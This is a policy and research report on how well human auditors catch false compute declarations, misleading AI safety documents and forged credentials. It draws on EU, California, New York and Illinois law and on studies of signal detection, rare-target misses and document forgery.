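# How reliably human auditors check AI developers' compute declarations and safety documentation

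## What auditors of AI developers are asked to check

In an AI audit, people outside a company examine what it claims about its AI systems. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed in advance, and describes the practice as well established in finance and health care but new in AI. This report covers audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the largest and most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders who assess these companies mostly work from public information, much of which the companies write themselves. Since 2024, the European Union and three American states have attached legal consequences to such documents. The value of these laws depends partly on whether a human reviewer would notice a forged, false or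 mistaken document.

### The documents

A compute declaration is a developer's statement of how much computation went into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The developer calculates the total either from the size of the model and its training data or from the number of chips and the hours they ran. Regulators use this total as a rough proxy for how capable, and therefore how dangerous, the model may be. In the EU, the European Commission uses the declaration to decide whether stricter rules apply to the model. Because the threshold is an exact number, a developer with a reason to understate its compute knows what total to stay below.

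Safety documentation takes several forms. A system card accompanies a new model and summarises its tests and safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which capabilities the company regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. A risk report presents an argument about how much danger remains, and an evaluation report describes the method and results of particular tests. Company staff write most of these documents, though outside evaluators write some of the evaluation reports. The company's managers rely on them when deciding whether to release a model. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that users, policymakers, investors and insurers also need to know whether the promised safeguards exist, because they decide whether to adopt, regulate, fund or insure the systems.

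The third kind of document is about the evaluators and auditors themselves. It includes certificates, accreditations, descriptions of their methods and statements about their financial ties. Evaluators and auditors write some of these themselves and get others from outside bodies. Developers read them when choosing an auditor, and state officials will read some of them under two new California laws. These documents bear on whether anyone should give weight to the audit that follows.

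### The duties in force and pending

The European Union ties its strictest rules for general-purpose models to a compute figure. Under Article 51 of its AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a model whose cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the rules on systemic risk. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model crosses that threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model is an exception. Developers must also keep technical documentation, which for these models includes the amount of computation used in training. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request, up to 3 per cent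 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act recommends that these large developers use outside evaluators but does not require it, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Act's independent "notified bodies" assess high-risk systems in fields such as biometric identification, as Verma and colleagues explain.

California set its line ten times higher. In Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, the California Legislature defined a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The count includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The developer of such a model must publish a transparency report no later than the moment of deployment. A large frontier developer, one with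 annual revenue above $500 million, has further duties:

- It must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year.
- Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part that outside evaluators played in them.
- It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months unless it notifies the Office of another reasonable schedule.

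These duties do not include declaring compute. The transparency report must give the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not the number of operations. Each developer determines for itself whether it exceeds the threshold, and the public sees only what the developer does as a result. Legislators foresaw this difficulty and instructed the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to these definitions every year, to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers meet them.

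SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, although the prohibition also binds smaller ones. Amendments to the bill added the good-faith exemption and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The wording doesn't make clear whether a false FLOP count would be a statement "about catastrophic risk."

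Two more California statutes, both signed in September 2026, deal with the auditors. SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how to designate "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must submit their qualifications, their methods and any documents the agency needs to verify the application. The agency's procedures for suspending a designation must consider material misrepresentations in the application, audit reports and required disclosures. Developers do not have to hire these organizations.

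The other statute creates a public registry. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering first. The auditor submits its certifications, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that includes the basis for any claim about the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes these beside a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The statute does not require the agency to check the certifications before publishing them, and it has no clause specifically about false statements. An auditor that violates any part of the statute can be removed from the registry and referred to the Attorney General. The agency can investigate only after somebody reports the auditor, so a forged certification could stay on the site until then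 unless the agency's regulations add a checking step.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition of a covered model and drops the third-party audit that an earlier draft required. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the required contents of a transparency report, which match California's and include no compute figure. It also notes that the act prohibits false or misleading statements. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

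New York also has a rule with no counterpart in SB 53. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), that office may, after a hearing, charge a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file or fails to correct false information. The clause does not mention what the developer believed when it filed.

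Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), signed on July 6, 2026, is the first state law to require large developers to retain an independent third party for a yearly audit of their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Wilson Sonsini describes its ban on materially false or misleading statements, which has a good-faith exemption, as similar to those of California and New York. Developers face civil penalties for such statements and for failing to obtain an audit. Only the Attorney General can enforce these penalties, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

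Carahsoft, a technology vendor, gives further details of the Illinois audit. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General also receive the report. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Carahsoft, the auditor measures the developer against its safety framework, which the developer wrote. A company that promises little in its framework will therefore find the audit easier to pass.

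On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. Because the accord is voluntary, it carries no legal penalty for a false statement, but the state prohibitions would still apply to a signatory that lied about catastrophic risk.

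### Who reads the documents, and for how long

The statutes specify what developers must publish in far more detail than who must examine it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports of critical safety incidents, but it does not require anyone to review frameworks or transparency reports, and it sets no number of reviewers or time for review. A developer may publish its transparency report on the day it releases the model, in which case the public cannot read the report until after the release decision it was supposed to inform.

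SB 813 and AB 1405 contain no staffing figures either. The closest official indication is a cost estimate for an earlier version of AB 1405. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the auditor programme. In New York, charges on developers will fund the new office, according to MultiState, but it is still unclear how many reviewers that money will pay for.

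SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before public release. SecureBio narrowed the scope of its assessment and got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another organisation that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. These figures come from evaluators, and testing a model is a bigger job than reading a document about one, but they give some idea of how fast an auditor would have to work to finish before release.

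### Four faults

A document can be wrong in ways that call for different checks. Suppose a developer used 1.2 × 10^26 operations across a model's original training run and later reinforcement learning, which puts the model over California's threshold. If the developer knowingly declares 9 × 10^25, that is falsification, meaning a statement made in order to deceive.

Now suppose that the developer's engineers add up the original run but forget the reinforcement learning, which SB 53 also counts. They may declare the same 9 × 10^25 operations by honest error, and their declaration would look identical to a deliberately false one. A reviewer who finds the missing operations can't tell from the number alone whether the error was deliberate. To find out, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as internal messages or an employee's testimony.

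A system card can mislead by omission even if every sentence in it is true. For example, a company might run six tests of whether its model helps people build a biological weapon, get bad results on two, and describe only the other four. Brundage and colleagues raise this concern about public information in general, from which outsiders can rarely tell whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A reviewer needs a record of every test the company ran to find the omission, because the four reported results may be perfectly consistent with one another. SB 53 also permits some omissions. Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, provided that they describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns permit and keep the unredacted text for five years.

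Some claims are too vague to test. No observation could show that "Our safeguards are robust and proportionate to the risk" is false. A reviewer with access to the filter could try to reproduce a more specific claim, such as "The filter blocked 97 of 100 attempts by outside testers." SB 53 leaves room for vague claims because it requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" a list of topics and largely lets the developer decide how much detail to give.

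The laws treat these faults differently. The state prohibitions most clearly cover falsification and may also cover misleading omissions. California does not punish honest errors if they were reasonable, whereas the European fines extend to negligent mistakes and incomplete answers. Vague claims are hard to punish under any of these rules, because an enforcer would first have to show that they were false or misleading. The type of fault also affects how to interpret any figure for how often reviewers catch "false" documents. A reviewer who is good at spotting arithmetic errors may be poor at spotting forgeries, so a study that planted only one of the two measures only how well reviewers detect that type.

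### Reading and verifying

A reviewer who reads a document has only the text and whatever else the developer has chosen to publish. Careful reading can reveal contradictory figures, implausible results and missing sections, but it can do little to detect a false statement that is consistent with the rest of that material. To verify the document, the reviewer has to compare it with outside evidence: chip logs, the model itself, unpublished test results, staff interviews or, for a certificate, the records of the body that supposedly issued it.

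Brundage and colleagues build their definition of frontier AI auditing on this distinction. They reserve the term for rigorous third-party verification based on deep and secure access to non-public information, and they grade audits by four assurance levels. The first level corresponds to the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more non-public material and rely less on the company's word. Only at the fourth can auditors rule out materially significant deception by the company. The third and fourth levels were not yet technically or organisationally feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026, so by this scale auditors following the best practice of that time could not rule out such deception. Many of the contributors work for organisations that carry out or promote such assessments, which makes their admission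 that the upper levels are out of reach more telling than their call for more auditing.

Even an auditor with full access may find that the record needed to settle a question does not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers often regard documenting training data and processing as time-consuming and optional, and that nobody rigorously enforces standards for it.

How far the new laws go beyond reading developers' documents to verifying their claims is open to dispute. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees the Illinois statute as a change from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also describes SB 53 as letting companies design their own risk management and government bodies verify their claims. The text of SB 53 supports the point about company design better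 than the point about verification, because its provisions on frontier developers give the Office of Emergency Services no express power to inspect a data centre or demand raw test results. Singer and colleagues concede that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

AB 1405 offers a limited way to tell the two activities apart. A registered auditor will have to state in its report which matters within the audit's scope it did not assess, and describe any material gaps in the evidence or access it had. The auditor must give the report to the company it audited, but the statute does not require either of them to publish it.

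## How a reviewer's reliability is measured, and why rare fakes are missed

The percentage of documents an auditor judged correctly can be a badly misleading measure of reliability, yet it will be the obvious figure to offer when auditors register in California and have to justify their claims of accuracy. If 1 per cent of the safety reports developers publish are false, a reviewer who approves every report without opening it will be right 99 per cent of the time.

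### What a flag is worth

Two other figures describe a reviewer better. The hit rate is the share of false documents that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound documents that the reviewer flags. Some researchers report misses instead of hits. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that passport officers accepted 14 per cent of fraudulent photos, which means their hit rate was 86 per cent. The reviewer who approves everything scores zero on both rates, raising no false alarms but catching no false documents.

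The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all documents under review that are false. Suppose a reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent checks 1,000 reports, 10 of which are false. The reviewer flags 8 of the false reports and 99 of the 990 sound ones, so only 8 of the 107 flags, or about 7.5 per cent, are correct. With the same hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, there would be about 10 wrong flags instead of 99, and about 45 per cent of the flags would be correct.

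| Reviewer | False reports caught (of 10) | Sound reports flagged (of 990) | Percent correct | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | (no flags) |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 10% | 8 | 99 | 89.9% | 7.5% |
| Hit rate 80%, false-alarm rate 1% | 8 | about 10 | 98.8% | 45% |

Judged by percent correct, the reviewer who does no work is the best of the three.

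Nobody knows what share of AI developers' documents are false, and the proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on that share. If 200 of the 1,000 reports were false, the reviewer with the 10 per cent false-alarm rate would make 160 correct flags and 80 wrong ones. A regulator who investigated every flagged developer would find something wrong two times out of three. If only 10 reports were false, more than nine in ten of the regulator's investigations would be of honest companies.

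### Skill and willingness to accuse

A reviewer's hit rate can rise because the reviewer gets better at telling false documents from sound ones, or merely because the reviewer becomes readier to accuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates the two. It assumes that every document arouses some degree of suspicion. False documents arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, C, is the degree of suspicion at which the reviewer decides to flag. Both follow from the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, using the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

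d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

C = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent has z values of 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 2.12 and C is 0.22. A d′ of zero means the reviewer is guessing, and a positive C means they lean towards approving.

Suppose this reviewer begins to require more evidence before flagging a report, while d′ stays at 2.12. If the hit rate falls to 50 per cent, the false-alarm rate must fall to about 1.7 per cent. Over the 1,000 reports, the reviewer now misses 5 fakes instead of 2 but wrongly flags only 17 sound reports instead of 99. The share of correct decisions rises from 89.9 to 97.8 per cent. A manager who counted only total errors would think the reviewer had improved, even though more than twice as many fakes are getting through.

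Reviewers who rate their suspicion on a scale, such as 1 to 6, provide more information than those who only say yes or no. Each possible cut-off on the scale gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and the curve through these pairs is the receiver operating characteristic. The area under it, or AUROC, is the probability that the reviewer gives a randomly chosen false document a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen sound one. It is 0.5 for a guesser and 1 for a perfect reviewer. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a d′ of 2.12 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.93. The AUROC takes no account of the base rate, so it is this high even for the reviewer whose flags were right 7.5 per cent of the time.

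All these measures require knowing which documents are false. In AI auditing usually nobody knows this, so researchers can measure only how much reviewers agree with one another. Raw agreement has the same weakness as percent correct, because two reviewers who each flag 2 per cent of documents at random will agree on 96 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing by the largest value that difference could have. For the two random reviewers, kappa is zero. Even a kappa of 1 would not show that the reviewers were right, since they might make the same mistakes. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people and face-recognition software tend to make errors on the same pairs of faces.

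A small test gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's reliability. A reviewer who catches 8 of 10 known fakes has a measured hit rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Only a few companies train frontier models, so an auditor could work for years without seeing enough proven fakes to narrow that range.

### Missing what is rare

The calculations above assumed that a reviewer's behaviour stays the same when fakes are rare, so the base rate changed only how likely a flagged document was to be fake. In experiments, however, people miss a larger share of fakes when fakes are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of fakes in a test where half the documents are fake may therefore catch a much smaller share in ordinary work.

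In an early study, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. When the researchers cut the share of pictures containing a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained screeners also miss rare targets.

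A hospital experiment is closer to an auditor's situation because it tested experts during their real work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers stayed rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When six radiologists later read all 100 cases together, half of them with cancer, they missed 12 per cent of the same cancers.

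People may miss items much more often when those items are very rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage. Players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The rarest items were different objects from the common ones, so differences in how hard the objects were to see could explain some of the gap.

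A few experiments have not found the effect. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, saw no rise in misses at low prevalence, even among novices, and suggest that their task may have been too easy. In face matching, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) cites two studies in which the frequency of mismatches did not significantly affect performance. One of them, by Bindemann and colleagues, compared groups on a single final mismatch after 49 earlier trials. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, object that the two faces in this final pair looked more alike than those in the earlier mismatches, so the group used to obvious mismatches could have missed it.

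### Professional ID screeners

Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested whether people who check IDs for a living are less prone to missing fakes when fakes are rare. In three online experiments, participants saw 100 pairs of images, each showing a person beside a photo on an ID, and rated from 1 to 6 how sure they were that the two were the same person. Fakes, in which the photo showed somebody else, made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the pairs, depending on the group. The researchers removed the IDs' security features or held them constant, so the task tested face comparison and not the detection of forged cards.

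The first experiment had 78 participants, of whom 24 had at least a year's experience of checking IDs. Those 24 were divided among three levels of prevalence and three kinds of feedback, an average of fewer than three per combination. The second experiment had 704 participants in the analysis. It replaced the still photo with a video of the person's head turning from side to side, and the driving licence with a US passport. It also separated bar staff from "access security", meaning border officers, airport screeners, police and guards. The third had 1,462 participants and added a 34-item questionnaire about their work and training.

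In all three experiments, participants accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare, and wrongly rejected a larger share of the genuine IDs when those were rare. Professionals followed the same pattern as laypeople. Bar staff did no better, although the researchers had thought they might because they probably see more fakes at work.

Most of the change was in the criterion. As fakes became rarer, participants in the second and third experiments became steadily more willing to accept an ID. Partial eta squared, roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation that prevalence accounts for, was 0.29 and 0.19 for the criterion, against 0.07 and 0.01 for discriminability. The first experiment's results were less clear. Discriminability was worse with 10 per cent fakes than with 50 per cent, but the criterion did not differ reliably between those two groups.

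Weatherford and colleagues plot their error rates without stating them in the text, but an earlier experiment by Papesh and Goldinger gives a sense of their size. According to Mueller and colleagues, participants in that experiment missed 25 per cent of mismatches when half of the trials were mismatches, and nearly 50 per cent when a tenth were.

Among 403 professionals who screened IDs in their current job, neither the days of training nor the years of experience they reported in the questionnaire predicted how many fakes they accepted. Those who normally used digital aids at work accepted more, by about 12 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 19). Only 62 people said they used such aids, which ranged from tools for checking watermarks to automatic matching against mugshots. The link may reflect the kinds of jobs they held more than any harm from the tools.

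It is unclear how far this applies to AI auditors. A face comparison is a quick perceptual judgement, whereas an auditor may spend days on an evaluation report and can ask for more evidence. The participants also faced no consequences for accepting a fake. Still, the shift seems to come from what people expect to see, and an auditor who has read 50 honest reports has reason to expect the next one to be honest too.

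### Stopping early or shifting the criterion

Researchers have proposed two main reasons why people miss rare targets. People who rarely find anything may stop looking before they reach the target, or they may look at it but demand stronger evidence before they report it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that includes both. In this model, a quitting threshold governs how long people search, and an identification threshold governs what they are willing to call a target.

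Haste explains some misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that observers responded faster when targets were rare, often knew right after answering that they had missed one, and caught the mistake when they could correct their last answer. In harder searches, such as those that used X-ray images of luggage, observers kept missing rare targets even when experimenters slowed them down and let them correct themselves. According to Weatherford and colleagues, Papesh and Goldinger's participants, who judged faces, had unlimited time and still made errors when they could reconsider their decisions.

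The pooled evidence also points to a shift in criterion rather than a loss of discriminability. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, each between low prevalence (1 to 30 per cent) and medium prevalence (40 to 60 per cent). At low prevalence the criterion moved towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). The difference in discriminability was 0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Expertise made no reliable difference. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. The true shift may be smaller than 1.8, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of it.

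Early stopping may still matter in AI auditing, though. Someone comparing two faces sees both on one screen, but a system card can run to hundreds of pages, and the one false figure may be in an appendix. According to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, a guide from a British security research centre, people search less persistently when targets are rare, and they also often look straight at one without recognising it. A reviewer of a long document could therefore stop before reaching the false figure, or read it without noticing that it is false.

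### Remedies

Telling reviewers after each decision whether they were right tends to worsen the problem of missed rare fakes. In three 2020 experiments, Weatherford and colleagues tested 259 students. In the first, all participants got feedback after errors, in the form of a two-second penalty screen for rejecting a genuine ID and a four-second one for accepting a fake. The other two compared feedback after every decision, feedback after errors only, and no feedback. With either kind of feedback, accuracy depended on how common fakes were. Without feedback, it did not reliably do so, although in the third experiment the criterion (how readily participants judged an ID to be fake) still shifted. Each combination of conditions had only about nine students, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

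This is probably because feedback teaches people how rare fakes are. In the 2021 experiments, Weatherford and colleagues also had participants look again at a pair they had just judged and consider its similarities or differences, but this did not reliably help either. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the criterion shift by about one standard deviation, with a wide margin of error (0.08 to 1.86).

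Auditors seldom learn whether a report they approved was false, so the effect of rarity on them may be weaker than in experiments with constant feedback. It may even reverse, because people who sort items one at a time without feedback sometimes begin to count more borderline cases as belonging to a category when it becomes rare. But the feedback that auditors do get is probably lopsided. Weatherford and colleagues point out that an ID screener who wrongly turns somebody away soon finds out, because the person produces other identification, but a screener who lets an impostor through does not. Likewise, a developer who is wrongly accused will object with evidence, while one whose false report passes will keep quiet. Over time, auditors would learn to accuse less.

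*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven other remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007, including making observers respond more slowly and having two people search together. Detection rose only when long stretches of rare targets without feedback were broken up by short bursts of common targets with feedback. The bursts also raised false alarms, as expected if they moved the observers' criterion and left their skill unchanged. Extra false alarms are a serious drawback at the base rates that matter here.

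Experimenters have also deceived observers about their performance. According to Caruso and colleagues, Kunar and colleagues exaggerated how many cancers participants had missed in a mammogram task, and the participants became too ready to report cancer. This method is hard to recommend because auditors would soon stop trusting an oversight body that lied to them about their work. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) found that reward reduces the low-prevalence effect, which suggests that paying auditors a bonus for each fake they find would be a more honest method. The bonus would need to be paired with a penalty for wrong accusations.

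Another option is to add a second reader, which reduced misses in an experiment by Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips, one of those that Caruso and colleagues pooled. Two independent reviewers, each with a hit rate of 80 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, would together catch 96 per cent of fakes if a flag from either counted, but they would also flag 19 per cent of sound reports. With 10 fakes in 1,000 reports, about 5 per cent of the reports they flagged would be fake. If the reviewers tend to miss the same fakes, the gain in hits will be smaller.

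Software can help, but people do not make full use of it. Mueller and colleagues gave participants the output of a face-recognition system that judged every pair in the test correctly. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9 per cent accurate on similar tests and that about 10 per cent of the pairs were mismatches. Anyone who copied the system's answers would have had a perfect score, but no participant achieved one. Participants who saw only the system's verdict, without a similarity score, were also more inclined to accept pairs and were overconfident about the difficult ones.

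The remedy used longest in practice is planting known fakes in the workload. At airports, threat image projection inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. CREST's *What improves people's ability to detect rare targets* advises that short bursts of planted images, spaced further apart, work as well as other schedules. It also cautions that the images may not look real enough to make screeners believe that threats are common. In medicine, however, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) reports that inserting known cancers did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

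Nobody seems to have tried planting fakes among AI safety documents. The small number of frontier developers would make it easier in one respect, because an auditor who reads 20 real reports a year would need only five fakes for a fifth of the pile to be false. The fakes would also give the oversight body a direct but rough measure of the auditor's hit rate, even if they did nothing to improve it. But experts would need a long time to write a convincing false evaluation report, and the auditor would spend days checking each one. The type of fake would also matter, because in experiments with letters, planted targets mainly helped people find more targets of the same kind. An auditor who practised on planted arithmetic errors might therefore still miss a forged certificate.

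## Forged documents and credentials

An AI evaluator can claim a qualification it lacks by presenting either a forged certificate or a genuine one. If the certificate is genuine, a reviewer will find nothing wrong with it, however long they examine it.

### Four kinds of false credential

Suppose a company that wants to test frontier models tells a developer that it is accredited under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation means that a specialised body has assessed the laboratory and judged it competent to run particular tests. The company's claim could be false in four ways.

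The company may have forged the certificate, by making one from scratch or by changing the name, date or list of tests on a real one. It may have obtained a genuine certificate by fraud, for instance by showing the accreditation body invented test records. It may be using somebody else's genuine certificate, such as one issued to a former parent company or to a laboratory with a similar name. Or it may hold a genuine certificate from an issuer that accredits anybody who pays.

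| Kind of false credential | What a close look at the document could reveal | What the issuer would answer if asked |
|---|---|---|
| Forged document | Sometimes an error in layout, wording or numbers | That it has no such record, or a different one |
| Genuine document obtained by fraud | Nothing | That the document is genuine |
| Genuine document used by the wrong holder | Nothing wrong with the paper, though the details may not fit the holder | That the document is genuine but belongs to someone else |
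| Genuine certificate from a worthless issuer | Only the issuer's name, which the reviewer must then look up | That the document is genuine |

Inspecting the document itself exposes only careless forgeries. Most research on human reviewers covers forgeries and borrowed documents, because both are easy to create or stage in an experiment.

### Matching people to their documents

The passport experiment by White and colleagues tested how well professionals notice a borrowed document. Thirty officers at the Sydney Passport Office compared students who came to their desks with photographs shown on a laptop for ten seconds each. About half of the photographs showed a different student who looked similar. The students didn't know which photograph the officer was seeing, so their behaviour could not reveal whether it matched. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the mismatched photographs and rejected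 6 per cent of the valid ones.

The test was easier than the officers' real work. The valid photos were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each impostor from at most 17 students of the same sex, whereas a real fraudster can look for a lookalike. Impostors are also much rarer at a real counter, which tends to raise the share that people miss.

Two years later, White and colleagues gave 27 officers and 38 students pairs of photographs to compare, with no time limit. Some of the photos came from the students' official ID. Across both groups, participants wrongly judged about 29 per cent of same-person pairs to show two people, and about 11 per cent of different-person pairs to show one. Officers took longer than students but did better only when matching a new photo to an official one of the same person. Across the tests, some people made no mistakes, while others scored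 below 70 per cent where guessing would give 50.

A disguise makes it harder to compare a traveller's face with a passport photo. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (2020) describe a young man who boarded a flight from Hong Kong to Canada in a silicone mask, using an elderly man's passport. The deception was discovered only after he took off the mask on the plane. In their experiment, 54 visitors to London's Science Museum played passport officer with a masked traveller sitting two metres away. Half received a passport with a photo of the traveller in his mask, and 82 per cent of them accepted it. The others received a passport with a photo of a real man who resembled the mask, and 8 per cent of them accepted it.

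Robertson and colleagues then asked whether there was any other reason to refuse entry. Only 13 per cent of the visitors mentioned a mask. After the researchers explained that the traveller was sometimes a fraudster in a mask, 90 per cent said he was wearing one and 10 per cent still said he was not. Because the traveller wore the mask all evening, the experiment can't show how many visitors would have accused a bare-faced man after the same warning. The 8 per cent is also a rough figure, since it amounts to about two people.

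These results apply only partly to AI auditing. Someone could use a colleague's professional certificate in a video interview, but the certificate holder is usually a company, whose name and registration number are much easier to compare than faces. The more relevant result is that so few visitors raised the possibility of a mask until somebody suggested it. Similarly, a reviewer checking whether a certificate is in date may not consider whether it belongs to another company.

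### Signatures and handwriting

People are poor even at telling scans of their own signatures from copies traced on a tablet. Kazmierczyk and Turner (2021), in *Self-identification of electronically scanned signatures (ESS) and digitally constructed signatures (DCS)*, collected ten signatures from each of 100 people and scanned them. One of the researchers then traced copies with a stylus on a graphics tablet and tidied them up, which took about six minutes per signature. At least a week later, each participant saw ten signatures, some scanned and some traced, and said which they thought were genuine.

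Participants asked to tell their own signatures from copies were right 57.6 per cent of the time on average, and only one got all ten right. They correctly identified 56 per cent of their genuine signatures and 59 per cent of the copies. Sixteen participants tried again with a sheet of their original handwritten signatures beside them. Eight improved, six did worse, and the group's average rose from 60 to 69 per cent. The comparison misled some participants because they thought a signature on the screen was an exact tracing of one on the sheet.

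Trained examiners are much better than laypeople at judging whether a signature is authentic. Kam, Gummadidala and colleagues (2001), in *Signature authentication by forensic document examiners*, gave both groups six signatures known to come from one person and six unknown ones to compare with them. Examiners accepted a false signature as authentic in 0.49 per cent of cases and rejected an authentic one in 7.05 per cent. Laypeople made these errors in 6.47 per cent and 26.1 per cent of cases. Paying the laypeople under three incentive schemes made no significant difference to their results.

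Much of document examiners' advantage over lay people seems to come from avoiding false matches. In Kam and colleagues' *Writer identification by professional document examiners* (1997), more than 100 examiners compared pairs of handwritten documents to decide whether the same person had written both. They wrongly matched 6.5 per cent of the unknown documents, while a lay group wrongly matched 38.3 per cent. The two groups made correct matches at about the same rate, according to a federal court in Arizona that reviewed the experiment in *United States v. Hidalgo* (2002).

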